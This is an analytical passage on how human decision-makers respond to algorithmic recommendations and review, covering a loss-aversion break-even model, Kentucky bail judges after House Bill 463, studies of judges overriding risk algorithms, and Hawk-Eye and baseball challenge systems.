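At λ = 2, the advice is worth nothing when the machine is about 64% accurate, and it does harm below that. A judge who made good use of a machine with 60% accuracy would make one error fewer in every 100 cases, but loss aversion adds more than two, so the judge would be better off without the advice. At 90% accuracy, the same loss aversion adds about two errors in 1,000 cases.

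*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) splits the benefit of advice in the same way. It takes the value of the information the AI adds to what the person already knows, then subtracts a behavioural penalty for using the advice badly. Advice does harm when the penalty exceeds that value. In the table, as accuracy rises from 50% to 90%, the information becomes worth more and the penalty falls from 0.028 to 0.002.

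The break-even accuracy depends on λ:

| λ | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 1.31 | 56% |
| 1.955 | 64% |
| 2.25 | 66% |
| 10 | 73% |

The break-even accuracy stays below the judge's own accuracy of 75%, however large λ becomes. A machine that is right more often than the person it advises is therefore above the break-even accuracy at any λ. These figures are illustrative and depend on the assumed spread of the judge's probabilities, so 64% is not a standard for real systems.

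### A machine that must always recommend something

At 50% accuracy, the machine's recommendations are no more informative than a coin toss. If the judge were not loss averse, a designer could make such a machine harmless without switching it off, for instance by having it always recommend jail. The judge would learn nothing from the recommendation and would decide as they would without the machine.

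With λ = 2 this no longer works. Always recommending "jail" still lowers the judge's threshold from 1/2 to 1/3, which raises the expected loss from 0.25 to 0.278. Always recommending "release" raises the threshold to 2/3 and gives the same loss. Any mixture of the two also gives 0.278, because each recommendation moves the threshold without carrying any information. The designer can bring the loss back to 0.25 only by sometimes giving no recommendation.

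McLaughlin and Spiess prove more generally that, in some settings, every rule for choosing between the two recommendations leads to a higher expected loss than having no machine. Their proof uses very large extra losses and a machine that knows much less than the judge, but λ = 2 is enough in the coin-tossing example.

However, this result holds only if overruling either recommendation carries an extra loss. If public criticism follows only misses, as it might for a judge, overruling "release" carries no extra loss, so a machine that always recommends release would leave the judge's threshold unchanged.

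The argument also assumes that a recommendation can be a reference point even if it carries no information. A judge who knew that the program printed "jail" on every file would probably stop comparing outcomes with it. But an auditor might still make the comparison, and the file would still show that the judge had released someone against a recommendation. So institutional blame is a better reason than private regret to expect harm from a very weak program.

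### How much the human knows

The judge's knowledge matters as much as the machine's accuracy. In this example, the judge is equally reliable in every case, the machine is right 60% of the time, good and bad outcomes are equally common, and each type of error causes a loss of 1. If λ = 2, the judge overrules the machine only when the judge's chance of being right is above two thirds.

A judge with 70% accuracy falls short of that. When the judge and the machine disagree, the judge is right 61% of the time, which is enough to justify overruling the machine but not enough for a judge with λ = 2 to do it. The judge therefore follows the machine in every disagreement, and the judge's error rate rises from 30% to 40%.

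| Judge's accuracy | Value of advice, λ = 1 | Value of advice, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 65% | 0 | −0.05 |
| 70% | 0 | −0.10 |
| 74% | 0 | −0.14 |
| 80% | 0 | 0 |

The harm grows with the judge's accuracy until 75%, where it disappears because the judge is then confident enough to overrule the machine every time. People who know clearly more than the machine but are rarely certain have the most to lose. Someone who knows less than the machine does better to follow it anyway. A more accurate machine leaves less room for harm. If it is right 90% of the time, the most a judge of this kind can lose is just under 5 percentage points.

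*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment in which people had little to lose by following an AI's advice. The AI was right in 75% of trials, and people who overrode it were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. Presenting the advice in different ways changed how often people followed it, but not how well they told correct advice from incorrect advice. If people follow both kinds one percentage point more often, they gain 0.75 of a point from the correct advice and lose 0.25 from the incorrect advice, a net gain of half a point in accuracy. Loss aversion would have improved these people's results by making them follow the advice more often, although they should have done so even without it.

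People can also give advice too little weight. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley (2021) had participants detect a signal either unaided or with an automated aid that was 60%, 85% or 96% reliable. The two better aids improved performance, but the 60% aid did not. Participants gave all three aids too little weight, which was close to the right approach for the 60% aid but wasted much of the benefit of the better ones. The results therefore don't show that an aid must be more than 60% accurate to break even. A weak aid's failure to help is also poor evidence of recommendation dependence unless the researcher finds that people followed it too often.

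McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, cite evidence that algorithmic assistants repeatedly fail to improve human decisions. Recommendation dependence can explain why an assisted human does worse than an unassisted one. By itself it cannot explain why the machine alone would do better than the assisted human, because a judge with λ above 1 still does at least as well as the clerk. Those cases need another explanation, such as the human misreading the advice or ignoring it too often.

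### Other ways advice can do harm

Amin and colleagues study correlation neglect, treating two opinions as independent when they rest on some of the same evidence. A doctor might see a worrying test result, receive an AI recommendation based largely on that result, and count it twice. The doctor's threshold stays the same, but the doctor overestimates the risk. When the overlap is moderate, this model also has a range in which a weak AI does harm and a stronger one helps. A break-even accuracy above 50% therefore does not show which mechanism produced it.

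In Amin and colleagues' model, a good enough AI does better alone than with a human who keeps double-counting. But if recommendation dependence is the only problem, keeping the human never raises the error rate, because the human overrules the machine only with good reason. In the break-even example at λ = 2, a machine with 90% accuracy makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases by itself and 92 when it advises the judge, so replacing the judge to prevent over-following would add 8 errors.

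Advice might also do harm by making people lazy, since a judge who reads "jail" may not bother to study the file. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) models someone who gets advice and then decides how much more information to gather, where the effort required depends on how much uncertainty the information removes. In this model, when only two outcomes are possible, advice never lowers the average quality of the final decision, whatever the actions and payoffs. The person may gather less information, but on average the advice makes up for it. Bail in the McLaughlin and Spiess model has only two outcomes, good and bad, so saving effort cannot produce the harm in the tables above unless the judge also misreads the advice or weighs errors differently.

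The guarantee fails when there are three possible conditions. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a treatment helps patients with a severe condition, slightly helps those with a mild one, and harms those with a third. Advice can make the doctor confident enough to stop testing, even though further tests would have improved the treatment decision.

### When the human and the designer disagree about costs

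Over-following can reduce the expected loss if the judge and the designer disagree about how bad each error is.

In this example, a machine is right 80% of the time, and the designer assigns a loss of 1 to each type of error. The judge thinks a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm. Without advice, the judge jails anyone with a risk above 20%, and the expected loss is 0.34 by the designer's values. Advice reduces this loss to 0.215 if λ = 1 and to 0.183 if λ = 2.

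The gain comes from the "release" recommendations. The designer wants the judge to follow them whenever the judge's own estimate is 80% or lower. Without loss aversion, the cautious judge follows them only up to 50%, and with λ = 2 this limit rises to 67%. The "jail" recommendations make the judge even more cautious, but the judge was already jailing nearly everyone in that group, so little changes. The expected loss rises to 0.20 as λ grows without limit, so more loss aversion is not always better.

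This may well describe some real judges. Albright argues that judges fear visible mistakes and that a recommendation can shield them from blame. A court that thinks its judges jail too many people might then welcome some over-following of "release" recommendations, although over-following "jail" recommendations would still be a problem.

### Whose losses count

The expected loss leaves out what the judge feels, but a designer who sees the extra costs as real could include them.

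In the two-score example with equal costs and λ = 2, the judge goes against the advice and is wrong in 1/36 of cases, and each of these errors feels worse by 1. Including this extra loss raises the total loss from 5/36 to 1/6 and lowers the value of the advice from 1/9 to 1/12. In the break-even example, the machine would have to be right about 70% of the time, instead of 64%, for its advice to be worth having.

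Counting how errors feel to the judge also changes which decisions are mistakes. A training course might teach the judge to decide as if λ were 1, without changing how errors feel. The error rate would fall from 5/36 to 1/8, so the designer would call the course a success. But errors made against the advice would rise from 1/36 to 1/16 of cases, and the total loss, including the judge's feelings, would rise from 1/6 to 3/16. Measured by total loss, the judge was right to follow the program so closely before the course.

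In *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, Reck and Seibold (2026) find that which welfare effects to count depends on whether reference dependence reflects a bias. They apply this approach to retirement in Germany and find that local increases in the normal retirement age improve welfare, while financial incentives to retire later have ambiguous effects.

Judges' decisions cannot show which version of the model applies to advice, because the version with extra costs and the one based on gains and losses predict the same decisions but different feelings. With λ = 2 in the two-score example, the version based on gains and losses predicts that the judge feels an average gain of 1/12 per case. Judges could therefore be glad to have a program that causes them to make more errors than necessary.

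For bail, the case for leaving out the judge's feelings seems strong, since a defendant's time in jail matters more than a judge's discomfort. A doctor's legal risk is harder to dismiss. The time people spend on a decision also matters, and advice can save some of it. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, advice leaves the decision-maker better off if we count the saved effort, but lowers decision quality by 17.6%.

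## Bail judges in Kentucky: the same risk levels with and without a recommendation

Researchers can observe recommendation dependence in real decisions when judges start receiving a recommendation but their information about the risk stays the same. This situation is rare because courts usually adopt a risk prediction and a recommendation based on it at the same time. Albright found an exception in Kentucky, where judges had access to a risk level for years before a law attached a recommendation to it in June 2011.

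### What changed in June 2011

After an arrest in Kentucky, a pretrial officer interviews the defendant, fills in a checklist and phones a judge within 24 hours. The judge decides on bail in a few minutes, without seeing the defendant. The checklist has 12 yes-or-no questions, each worth a set number of points. A pending case adds 7 points, for example, and a previous misdemeanor conviction adds 2. The officer converts the total into a level: low (0–5), moderate (6–13) or high (14–24). The judge hears only the level.

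House Bill 463, which took effect on June 8, 2011, recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change how risk was calculated. A judge who disagreed with the recommendation had to give the officer a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk".

Release without money bail is the risky option here, and money bail is the safe one. Money bail is less drastic than jail because defendants who can pay go home, but many cannot. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes the case of Keith White, whom Kentucky police arrested in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. The judge set bail at $7,500, and White spent 83 days in jail.

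The legislature wanted judges to be far more lenient than they had been. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been releasing only 32% of defendants without money bail. A recommendation that matched what judges were already doing would have covered only scores below 4, rather than all scores below 14.

### Two rival predictions

Let p be the probability that a defendant released without money bail will miss court or face a new arrest, and q the probability that a defendant given money bail stays in jail. Write c_D for the judge's cost of keeping someone in jail. In Albright's model, the judge releases without money bail if

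p × c_M ≤ q × c_D.

The cost c_D applies to everyone who stays in jail, because nobody can find out which of them would have caused trouble. The cost of a miss, c_M, is mostly public blame. Suppose half of the defendants given money bail cannot pay, and c_M is four times c_D. The threshold is then 0.5/4, or 12.5%.

If recommendations affect only beliefs, the law should have had no effect, because a judge who already knows that a defendant is at moderate risk learns nothing more from a recommendation that follows automatically from that level. But if a recommendation takes some of the blame for a miss away from the judge, c_M falls for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Halving it would raise the threshold to 25%, so judges would set money bail less often. Neither theory predicts a change for high-risk defendants.

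The first prediction depends on judges knowing what the risk levels mean. A "moderate" label means that a defendant is riskier than someone labelled "low", but it gives no probability. A judge might conclude from the new law that moderate-risk defendants are safer than they had seemed, so the law would change the judge's beliefs about risk. Experienced judges probably already had some idea of how risky these defendants were, although they could learn this only from defendants they released.

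### Comparing risk levels before and after the law

Albright used about 131,000 first bail decisions that district judges made between March 18, 2011 and June 30, 2013. Kentucky changed the points in its checklist at the start of that period and replaced the checklist just after it ended, so every defendant in the data has a score from the same formula. The court records give each defendant's risk level but not the score, so she recalculated the score from the checklist answers.

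Among other reforms, the law also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanors. This could have changed the mix of people who came before a judge, so Albright left those offences out.

Her main comparison, a differences-in-differences, takes the change in lenient decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants and subtracts the change for high-risk defendants. The subtraction removes the effect of any general increase in leniency in June 2011, which would have benefited high-risk defendants too.

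| Defendants | Released without money bail before the law | Increase due to the law (percentage points) | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All low and moderate risk | 31% | about 15 | about 50% |
| Score of 0 | 60% | 14.8 | 25% |
| Score of 13 | 18% | 10.1 | nearly 60% |
| Misdemeanor and no risk factors | 66% | 14–15 | 22% |

Leniency increased at every score from 0 to 13 but did not increase similarly for high-risk defendants. Judges are therefore unlikely to have taken the lack of a recommendation for high-risk defendants as advice to set money bail. The two groups had also followed similar trends before the law, although the data cover less than three months of that period.

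### Comparing defendants on either side of the cutoff

Defendants who scored 13 got the recommendation and those who scored 14 did not, even though their predicted risks were almost the same. After the law, judges were 12.7 percentage points more likely to release defendants just below this cutoff without money bail.

The recommendation explains only part of this gap. The level also changes at the cutoff, from high to moderate, and people just above it are more likely to have a previous felony conviction. But both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points, which leaves 6.2 points for the recommendation. Among defendants with a score of 14, judges released only 16% without money bail, so 6.2 points is an increase of about 40%.

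The first method gave 10.1 points for defendants with a score of 13, who are nearly the same group. The evidence for an effect is therefore stronger than that for its exact size.

### Judges who had not been using the risk level

The most serious problem with both comparisons is that the law also required judges to consider the risk level. Before June 2011, the officer and the judge could leave it out of their call. The law may therefore have introduced the prediction and the recommendation together for some judges, which Albright was trying to avoid.

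The court records do not show what officers and judges discussed, so she used the cutoff between low and moderate risk to estimate how often judges considered the risk level before the law. The level changes at that cutoff too, but the recommendation is the same on both sides, so any gap in leniency there must come from the level. The gap was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it. If everyone who considers the level reacts to it in the same way, judges were already using it in 7.9/9.9, or about 80%, of cases.

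The remaining 20% could account for part of the 6.2 points at the upper cutoff. Let L be the effect there of hearing "moderate" instead of "high". The effect of the recommendation is then

6.2 − 0.20 × L.

The 6.5-point gap before the law consisted of 0.80 × L plus any effect of the difference in felony convictions, so L was at most 8.1 points. The recommendation therefore added 4.6 to 6.2 points, a relative increase of 30–40%. Albright's estimate for marginal cases has come down from 50% in her March 2024 version.

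The 80% figure is itself uncertain, since the difference between 7.9 and 9.9 is not statistically significant. If the true share were w, the same reasoning would give a lower bound of

6.2 − 6.5 × (1 − w)/w.

This reaches zero when w is about 51%. So at these point estimates, the finding would hold unless judges had been ignoring the risk level in nearly half of all cases. The gap before the law also comes from less than three months of data, and the range of 4.6 to 6.2 does not account for the sampling error in that gap.

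Albright's other check uses people charged with a misdemeanor who had no risk factors, about 7% of cases. The judge can easily tell from the phone call that they are low risk, so the word "low" should add no information. Leniency still increased by about 15 points.

This result is also a clue to the mechanism. Before the law, judges set money bail or ordered detention for about 34% of these defendants, and the recommendation reversed more than four in ten of those decisions. Among all low- and moderate-risk defendants, it reversed just over two in ten. McLaughlin and Spiess predict that extra penalties for errors matter most in uncertain cases, and these cases look clear. Cover could still explain the result if some judges had very low thresholds. But the requirement to give a reason may have played a part, because it is hard for a judge to call someone a "flight risk" if they have never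 missed a court date.

### Cover for mistakes

Albright's explanation is that judges take less blame for a mistake if they were following a recommendation. If a released defendant commits a crime, she told McKay, "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature".

Kentucky judges have reason to worry about blame. When legislators considered further bail reform in February 2019, one judge told them that judges needed discretion because they had "obligations to our voters", according to The Advocate-Messenger's *Judges* (2019). Albright also cites a report that judges in New York City routinely said they were releasing people only because the law forced them to.

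Cover makes an error cheaper when the judge follows the advice. In the McLaughlin and Spiess model, an error becomes more expensive when the judge goes against it. These sound like different theories, but they can produce exactly the same decisions. Suppose a miss after a "release" recommendation costs the judge only a fraction k of c_M. Using the costs from the earlier bail model, the threshold is

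c_F / (c_F + k c_M).

Dividing the top and bottom by k gives

(c_F / k) / (c_F / k + c_M),

which is the threshold of a judge who bears the full blame for a miss but finds a false alarm 1/k times as bad as usual. The extra cost of a false alarm is Δ_F = c_F(1/k − 1). With k = 1/2, this is the earlier case in which half the usual blame had the same effect as λ = 2. Bail decisions alone cannot tell the two judges apart, however many of them a researcher collects. The judges would feel differently about the program, though, because cover makes their job easier and an extra cost makes it harder.

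Neither explanation establishes loss aversion. Cover from blame would make a judge more lenient even if the judge weighed gains and losses equally, and Kentucky's records don't include a separate measure of loss aversion (λ). Judges would also be more lenient if they faced a fixed penalty for departing from the recommendation, or if they simply respected the legislature's wishes.

The results rule out one version of the model as the whole explanation. If the only extra penalty were for misses made against a "jail" recommendation, nothing would have changed in Kentucky, where the only recommendation was for leniency. For the same reason, the data cannot show whether that penalty exists. Albright's evidence for it is anecdotal. In Milwaukee, a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime, and the district attorney faced calls for removal, partly because the bail did not fit the man's risk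 assessment.

Differences between judges might help identify the mechanism. In the March 2024 version, Albright found that Black defendants gained less from the recommendation than white defendants with the same score, mainly because judges who handled more Black defendants responded less to it. She suggests that these judges expected less political cover in more racially mixed places, but those places may differ in many other ways. Her November 2024 abstract used the phrase "reputational cover", whereas the newest abstract refers more broadly to effects on preferences, a wording that fits the evidence better.

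### Did the expected loss fall?

The recommendation probably brought decisions closer to what the legislature wanted. Out of every 1,000 defendants, about 900 got the recommendation, and the number released without money bail rose from about 280 to about 415. Judges still overruled the recommendation more than half the time. Kentucky resembles the earlier example in which a cautious judge and a more lenient designer disagree about how bad each kind of error is, and decisions move closer to what the designer wants when the judge follows "release" recommendations more often.

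Albright's study measures bail decisions, but the expected loss depends on what happened afterwards. Less money bail does not necessarily mean fewer people in jail, since some defendants would have paid the bail. The American Constitution Society (2018) concluded that Kentucky's reform had little or no effect on incarceration rates, although the risk assessment tool recommended less incarceration for a large share of defendants. Some judges followed the recommendations much more closely than others.

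The Intercept (2020) reported that release without bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after Kentucky made risk assessments mandatory, which is close to Albright's estimate. The law therefore seems to have changed the conditions of release more than the number of people in jail.

Another Kentucky program, which released low-level arrestees automatically, with no bail and no decision by a judge, gives an idea of the trade-off. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, found that the program cut the total hours people spent in detention by 43%. Missed court appearances rose by 3.3 percentage points, and new arrests by a statistically insignificant 0.7 points. Someone who considers a missed hearing much less serious than days in jail would count this as a lower expected loss. The program is only a rough guide to the effect of the 2011 recommendation, because it released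 everyone who qualified, while judges who received the recommendation still chose whom to release.

Some Kentucky legislators want to go further than a recommendation. *House Bill 327*, which went to a House committee in January 2026, would limit money bail to certain high-risk defendants.

### How good are judges' overrides?

Whether stronger adherence makes decisions worse depends on what information judges have that the algorithm lacks. Kentucky judges may have little such information. Albright listened to eight sample calls from 2019, which covered the defendant's name and age, the risk information, the charges and a description of the incident.

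*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) directly measured the value of overrides in a large mid-Atlantic city, using 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. Judges overruled the algorithm in 12% of cases where it recommended release and 54% of cases where it recommended detention, or 18% of cases overall.

A judge might overrule an algorithm because they weigh the costs differently, which is not a mistake. To set this aside, the study compares each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, the study compares that group with the 80% who have the lowest risk scores. A judge with useful private information should release a group with less misconduct than the algorithm's group.

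Nobody knows how the people a judge detained would have behaved if released. To estimate this, Angelova and colleagues relied on cases reaching judges more or less at random within a shift. Some judges release nearly everyone below a given risk score, so the misconduct rate among the people they release is close to what it would be if the whole group were released. The researchers plotted misconduct against release rates across judges and extended the line to a release rate of 100%.

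The researchers found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. On average, the misconduct rate among the people the judges released was 2.4 percentage points higher than if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release. About 69% of judges did worse than a random draw. The results were similar when the researchers counted only violent offences or weighted each kind of misconduct by its social cost, so a focus on the most serious risks does not explain the judges' worse performance.

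Judges in the city released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released committed misconduct. If everyone had been released, the estimated rate would have been 14.7%, which implies that only about 9% of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct. That last estimate has a wide margin of error, but it suggests that judges may have been detaining people who were safer than those they released.

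Recommendation dependence cannot explain this, because it makes judges overrule the algorithm only for strong reasons. These judges seem to have misread their private information. Angelova and colleagues found that the weaker judges gave too much weight to details such as an out-of-state address. They also detained more low-risk defendants after a defendant in another of their cases was arrested for a serious violent crime. In a survey, they gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

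Most judges in that city would therefore have reduced misconduct by following the algorithm's ranking more closely, whether they did so to protect themselves from blame, out of loss aversion or for convenience. For the best judges, following it more closely could have removed useful information from their decisions. The two groups overruled the algorithm about equally often, so a court could not identify the better judges by how often they followed it.

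Pressure to follow advice can still do harm when it affects only one kind of recommendation. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges facing reelection became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct rates changed little. Jailing more people with hardly any reduction in misconduct raises the expected loss for anyone who counts detention as a harm. The timing suggests that judges were responding to public blame, since their private loss aversion should not depend on the election calendar. But an election could simply make it worse for a judge to release someone who then commits misconduct, with or without a recommendation. Separating these explanations would require comparing equally risky defendants with and without a recommendation to detain.

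## Tennis line calls under Hawk-Eye: errors that a machine can overturn

In professional tennis, a line official calls a ball in or out, a player may challenge the call, and a camera system called Hawk-Eye then decides the challenge. Hawk-Eye gives the official no information about that ball before the call, but it can change the consequences of a wrong call. A bail recommendation, by contrast, can change both the judge's estimate of the risk and the consequences of an error, so the two effects are hard to separate.

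Tennis is a cleaner setting for studying how people respond when the consequences of their errors change. It can't be used to test whether advice becomes a reference point, because officials have no recommendation to compare the outcome with when they make the call.

### Why a mistaken "out" call is harder to put right

Hawk-Eye uses six to ten cameras around the court to reconstruct the ball's path, with an average error of 3.6 mm. In March 2006, the men's tour first let players use it to challenge calls. Players get two or three challenges per set and keep any that succeed. A large screen shows the result to the whole stadium.

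If an official calls a ball in and Hawk-Eye shows that it landed out, the challenger wins the point because play should have ended there. If the official calls a ball out and Hawk-Eye shows that it landed in, the players have already stopped, so the umpire has to judge whether the challenger's opponent could have returned the ball. The umpire replays the point if so and awards it to the challenger if not. Either decision can infuriate one of the players, so review gave officials a new reason to avoid mistaken "out" calls in particular.

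### Matches with and without review

Hawk-Eye recorded matches for television before tournaments let players challenge calls, so in *Human Responses to AI Oversight*, Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2025) could compare officials' calls with and without review. The results below come from the paper's November 2026 revision unless an earlier version is named.

The data cover 698 men's singles matches at 35 tournaments between 2005 and 2008, including 109 matches at seven tournaments without review. The study concentrates on the 16,812 balls that landed within 100 mm of a line, since officials rarely get the others wrong. Without review, officials miscalled 13.9% of these balls and 32.9% of those within 20 mm.

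Hawk-Eye's records show where each ball landed but not what the official called, so the researchers inferred the call from what happened next. If a player hit a ball out and still won the point, for example, the officials must have called it in. The researchers used separate records of players' challenges to recover calls that Hawk-Eye had reversed. A check against match videos showed that they had linked 136 of 143 challenges to the right point in Hawk-Eye's records.

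After review began, officials made more mistaken "in" calls and fewer mistaken "out" calls:

| Where the ball landed | Type of mistake | Change in mistake rate (percentage points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out, within 20 mm of the line | Mistaken "in" | +8.6 | 0.052 |
| In, within 20 mm of the line | Mistaken "out" | −4.1 | 0.256 |
| In, 20–40 mm from the line | Mistaken "out" | −7.7 | 0.028 |

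The fall of 4.1 points could easily be chance, judging by its p-value, which is the probability of a change at least this large if review had no effect. Comparing the two sides of the line gives stronger evidence. The change just outside the line exceeds the average change in the two bands inside it by 14.5 points (p = 0.034), which suggests that officials became more inclined to call a ball in when they were unsure. If they had only started to pay more attention, they would have made fewer mistakes on both sides.

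Many of the tournaments with review do not appear in the data without it, so differences between tournaments could explain part of this contrast. For the six tournaments observed under both systems, the contrast falls to 10.2 points (p = 0.152). Leaving out each of the six in turn gives estimates between 7.7 and 12.5 points, all with margins of error that include zero. The direction of the shift is consistent, but its size is very uncertain and it could still be due to chance.

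The shift also brought the share of "in" calls closer to the share of balls that landed in. In the February 2025 version of the study, officials called 42.8% of balls within 20 mm of the line "in" before Hawk-Eye review was introduced and 49.0% afterwards, while about 51–52% landed in during both periods. Officials had been calling too many of these balls out, a tendency Whitney and colleagues also found at Wimbledon in 2007. It fits laboratory evidence that people see a moving object as further along its path than it is.

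That suggests another explanation for the shift. Officials make the first call on a ball without Hawk-Eye's help, but they could learn from months of public corrections that they call "out" too often. They would then call more balls in even if each error were still as bad for them as before.

### Do officials just dislike being overruled?

The bail threshold from earlier also applies to a line call. Let p be the official's estimate of the probability that the ball landed out. If a mistaken "in" costs the official c_in and a mistaken "out" costs c_out, the official should call the ball in when

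p ≤ c_out / (c_in + c_out).

If a mistaken "out" and a mistaken "in" are equally bad, the official calls a ball out when the probability that it landed out is above 50%. Anything that makes a mistaken "out" relatively worse raises that threshold, so the official calls more doubtful balls in.

A general dislike of being overruled would have the opposite effect. Within 100 mm of the line, review corrected 34% of mistaken "in" calls but only 22% of mistaken "out" calls. If officials found every reversal equally embarrassing and cared about nothing else that review changed, they should have called more balls out, because a mistaken "in" was more likely to be overturned.

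Officials might instead care only about the final result, in which case review is a form of insurance. An error that Hawk-Eye corrects no longer matters to them, so the expected cost of a mistaken "in" falls to 0.66 of its old value and that of a mistaken "out" to 0.78. The threshold becomes

0.78 / (0.66 + 0.78) = 54%.

If replaying a point undoes only half the harm of a mistaken "out" call, such errors are still 89% as harmful on average as they were before Hawk-Eye, and the threshold for calling a ball out rises to 57%. Officials would then call more balls in even if they felt no embarrassment at being overruled.

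Officials' mistake rate within 100 mm of the line fell by about 1.1 percentage points, or 8%, under Hawk-Eye review, after adjusting for differences between calls and matches. If officials saw review only as insurance, both errors would matter less to them and they would have less reason to concentrate. An extra penalty that applies mainly to mistaken "out" calls can explain both the greater care and the shift towards "in". Almog and colleagues favour this explanation, and I think the awkward decision after a stopped rally makes it plausible. But the evidence for greater care is weak, because the margin of error around the 1.1-point fall includes zero.

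The calls reveal only the ratio of the two penalties, much as bail decisions could not separate protection from blame for mistakes from an extra penalty for overruling advice. The February 2025 version tried to go further with a model in which attention takes effort. It used calls without review to estimate how much effort, then worked out which penalties for errors would explain the calls with review. It concluded that officials cared 37% more about mistaken "out" calls under review, which would raise the threshold for calling a ball out from 50% to 58%.

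The November 2026 version no longer includes an estimate of this kind, and its published counts are a reason not to rely on the old one. The model's input should be the share of "in" calls that were correct, which was 89% without review, but the 2025 version used 85%, the share of balls landing in that officials called in. It also put the challenge rate for mistaken "out" calls at 45%, whereas review corrected 22% of them in the new counts. With the new counts, the same formula gives about 68% instead of 37%.

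### How officials react after a reversal

Officials also changed their calls during a match. After Hawk-Eye reversed an "out" call, their shift towards calling later balls "in" was 11.5 points larger than after an unsuccessful challenge to an "out" call (p = 0.004). After it reversed an "in" call, their shift towards "out" was 6.7 points larger than after an unsuccessful challenge (p = 0.078). The difference between these two effects could easily be due to chance (p = 0.363).

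The rules for correcting an error are the same before and after a reversal, so a fixed aversion to each type of error cannot explain these shifts. Officials may have learned that they were misjudging balls in one direction, which would change their beliefs. Or a public correction may have made them more anxious about repeating the same mistake, which would change how strongly they want to avoid it. Tennis therefore separates these two effects less completely than the order of events suggests.

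The shift grew slowly, which also fits both explanations. It was larger from the second half of 2007 onwards than in the first year and a half of review. Officials could have been gradually correcting a bias or learning how unpleasant it is to have an "out" call reversed.

In the 2025 version, the shift was statistically significant in the early rounds of tournaments but not from the quarterfinals on, when organizers can choose the best officials. This resembles McLaughlin and Spiess's prediction that extra penalties for errors have more effect on less experienced people. Later rounds also have higher stakes, but the researchers found no similar difference between more and less prestigious tournaments, so stakes are a less likely explanation. But there are fewer observations from the later rounds, so an effect there is harder to detect.

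### What review is worth

A tournament deciding whether to pay for Hawk-Eye could use officials' past calls to estimate how many mistakes players' challenges would correct. This estimate assumes that officials will keep making the same calls. Almog and colleagues compare this fixed-decision value with the full-response value, which uses the calls officials actually made under review.

Without review, officials made 147 mistaken "in" calls and 217 mistaken "out" calls on 2,622 close balls. If they had made the same calls with review, and Hawk-Eye had corrected 34% of the mistaken "in" calls and 22% of the mistaken "out" calls, about 97 and 170 would have remained, or 10.20 errors per 100 close calls. With review, officials actually made 1,769 mistakes on 14,190 close balls. Hawk-Eye corrected 489 of them, leaving 1,280 errors, or 9.02 per 100.

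| Errors remaining per 100 close calls | Mistaken "in" | Mistaken "out" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 5.61 | 8.28 | 13.88 |
| Review, with officials' decisions held fixed | 3.71 | 6.49 | 10.20 |
| Review, with officials' response included | 4.10 | 4.92 | 9.02 |

Review removes 3.68 errors per 100 close calls in the first calculation, which holds decisions fixed, and 4.86 in the second. If every error is equally bad, the tournament could justify spending about 32% more on the system than the first calculation implies.

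The comparison changes if a mistaken "in" is much worse than a mistaken "out". The officials' response adds 0.39 mistaken "in" calls per 100 and removes 1.57 mistaken "out" calls. If a mistaken "in" is k times as bad, the response does more harm than good when

0.39k > 1.57,

which means when k is above about 4. Review would still be better than no review, because it leaves fewer errors of both kinds. But the fixed-decision value would then overstate the benefit.

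The figure of 4 depends partly on where the players happened to hit the ball. Slightly more of the close balls landed out in the matches with review, which gave officials more chances to call "in" by mistake. If both calculations use the same mix of balls, the reversal comes at a ratio of about 5. The 32% is also uncertain, because it depends on the small fall in officials' own mistakes, which could be chance. The benefit of the corrections is much more certain.

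The distinction between first calls and final decisions also explains how officials could get worse at some calls while matches became fairer. Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires' Calls?* (2024) reported that mistakes on the closest serves rose by 22.9% after review began. Daniel Martin, one of the study's authors, said in the article that the research measures how good the umpires are, and that "final decisions are way better."

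Tournaments can also remove the human's first call, and with it any response to being overruled. Wimbledon replaced its line judges with an electronic system in 2025, but this did not remove every human error. *Wimbledon blames human error for glaring mistake by electronic system* (Fendrich, 2025) reported that someone accidentally switched the system off for three points on Centre Court.

### Baseball's challenge system

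Major League Baseball introduced a challenge system in 2026. When a batter lets a pitch go by, the home-plate umpire calls it a strike if it crossed the strike zone and a ball if it missed. The batter, pitcher or catcher can challenge the call, and the Automated Ball-Strike System upholds or overturns it. Each team starts with two challenges and keeps those that succeed. An overturned call changes the count of balls and strikes, and there is no stopped rally to resolve, so baseball umpires lack the main reason tennis officials have to favour one error over the other.

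Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, analyzed 4.1 million calls from 2015 to August 2026 to estimate where baseball umpires switched from calling balls to calling strikes, and how sharply. In 2026 this boundary moved further inward than expected from the trend of the previous 11 seasons, while its sharpness stayed close to the trend.

For four-seam fastballs near the edge of the strike zone, umpires called strikes on 25.0% of those outside it in 2026, compared with an average of 41.9% in earlier seasons. They still called balls on about 15% of those inside it. There was more of a trade-off with changeups, a slower pitch, as mistaken strikes fell from 40.8% to 20.2% but mistaken balls rose from 13.3% to 18.1%.

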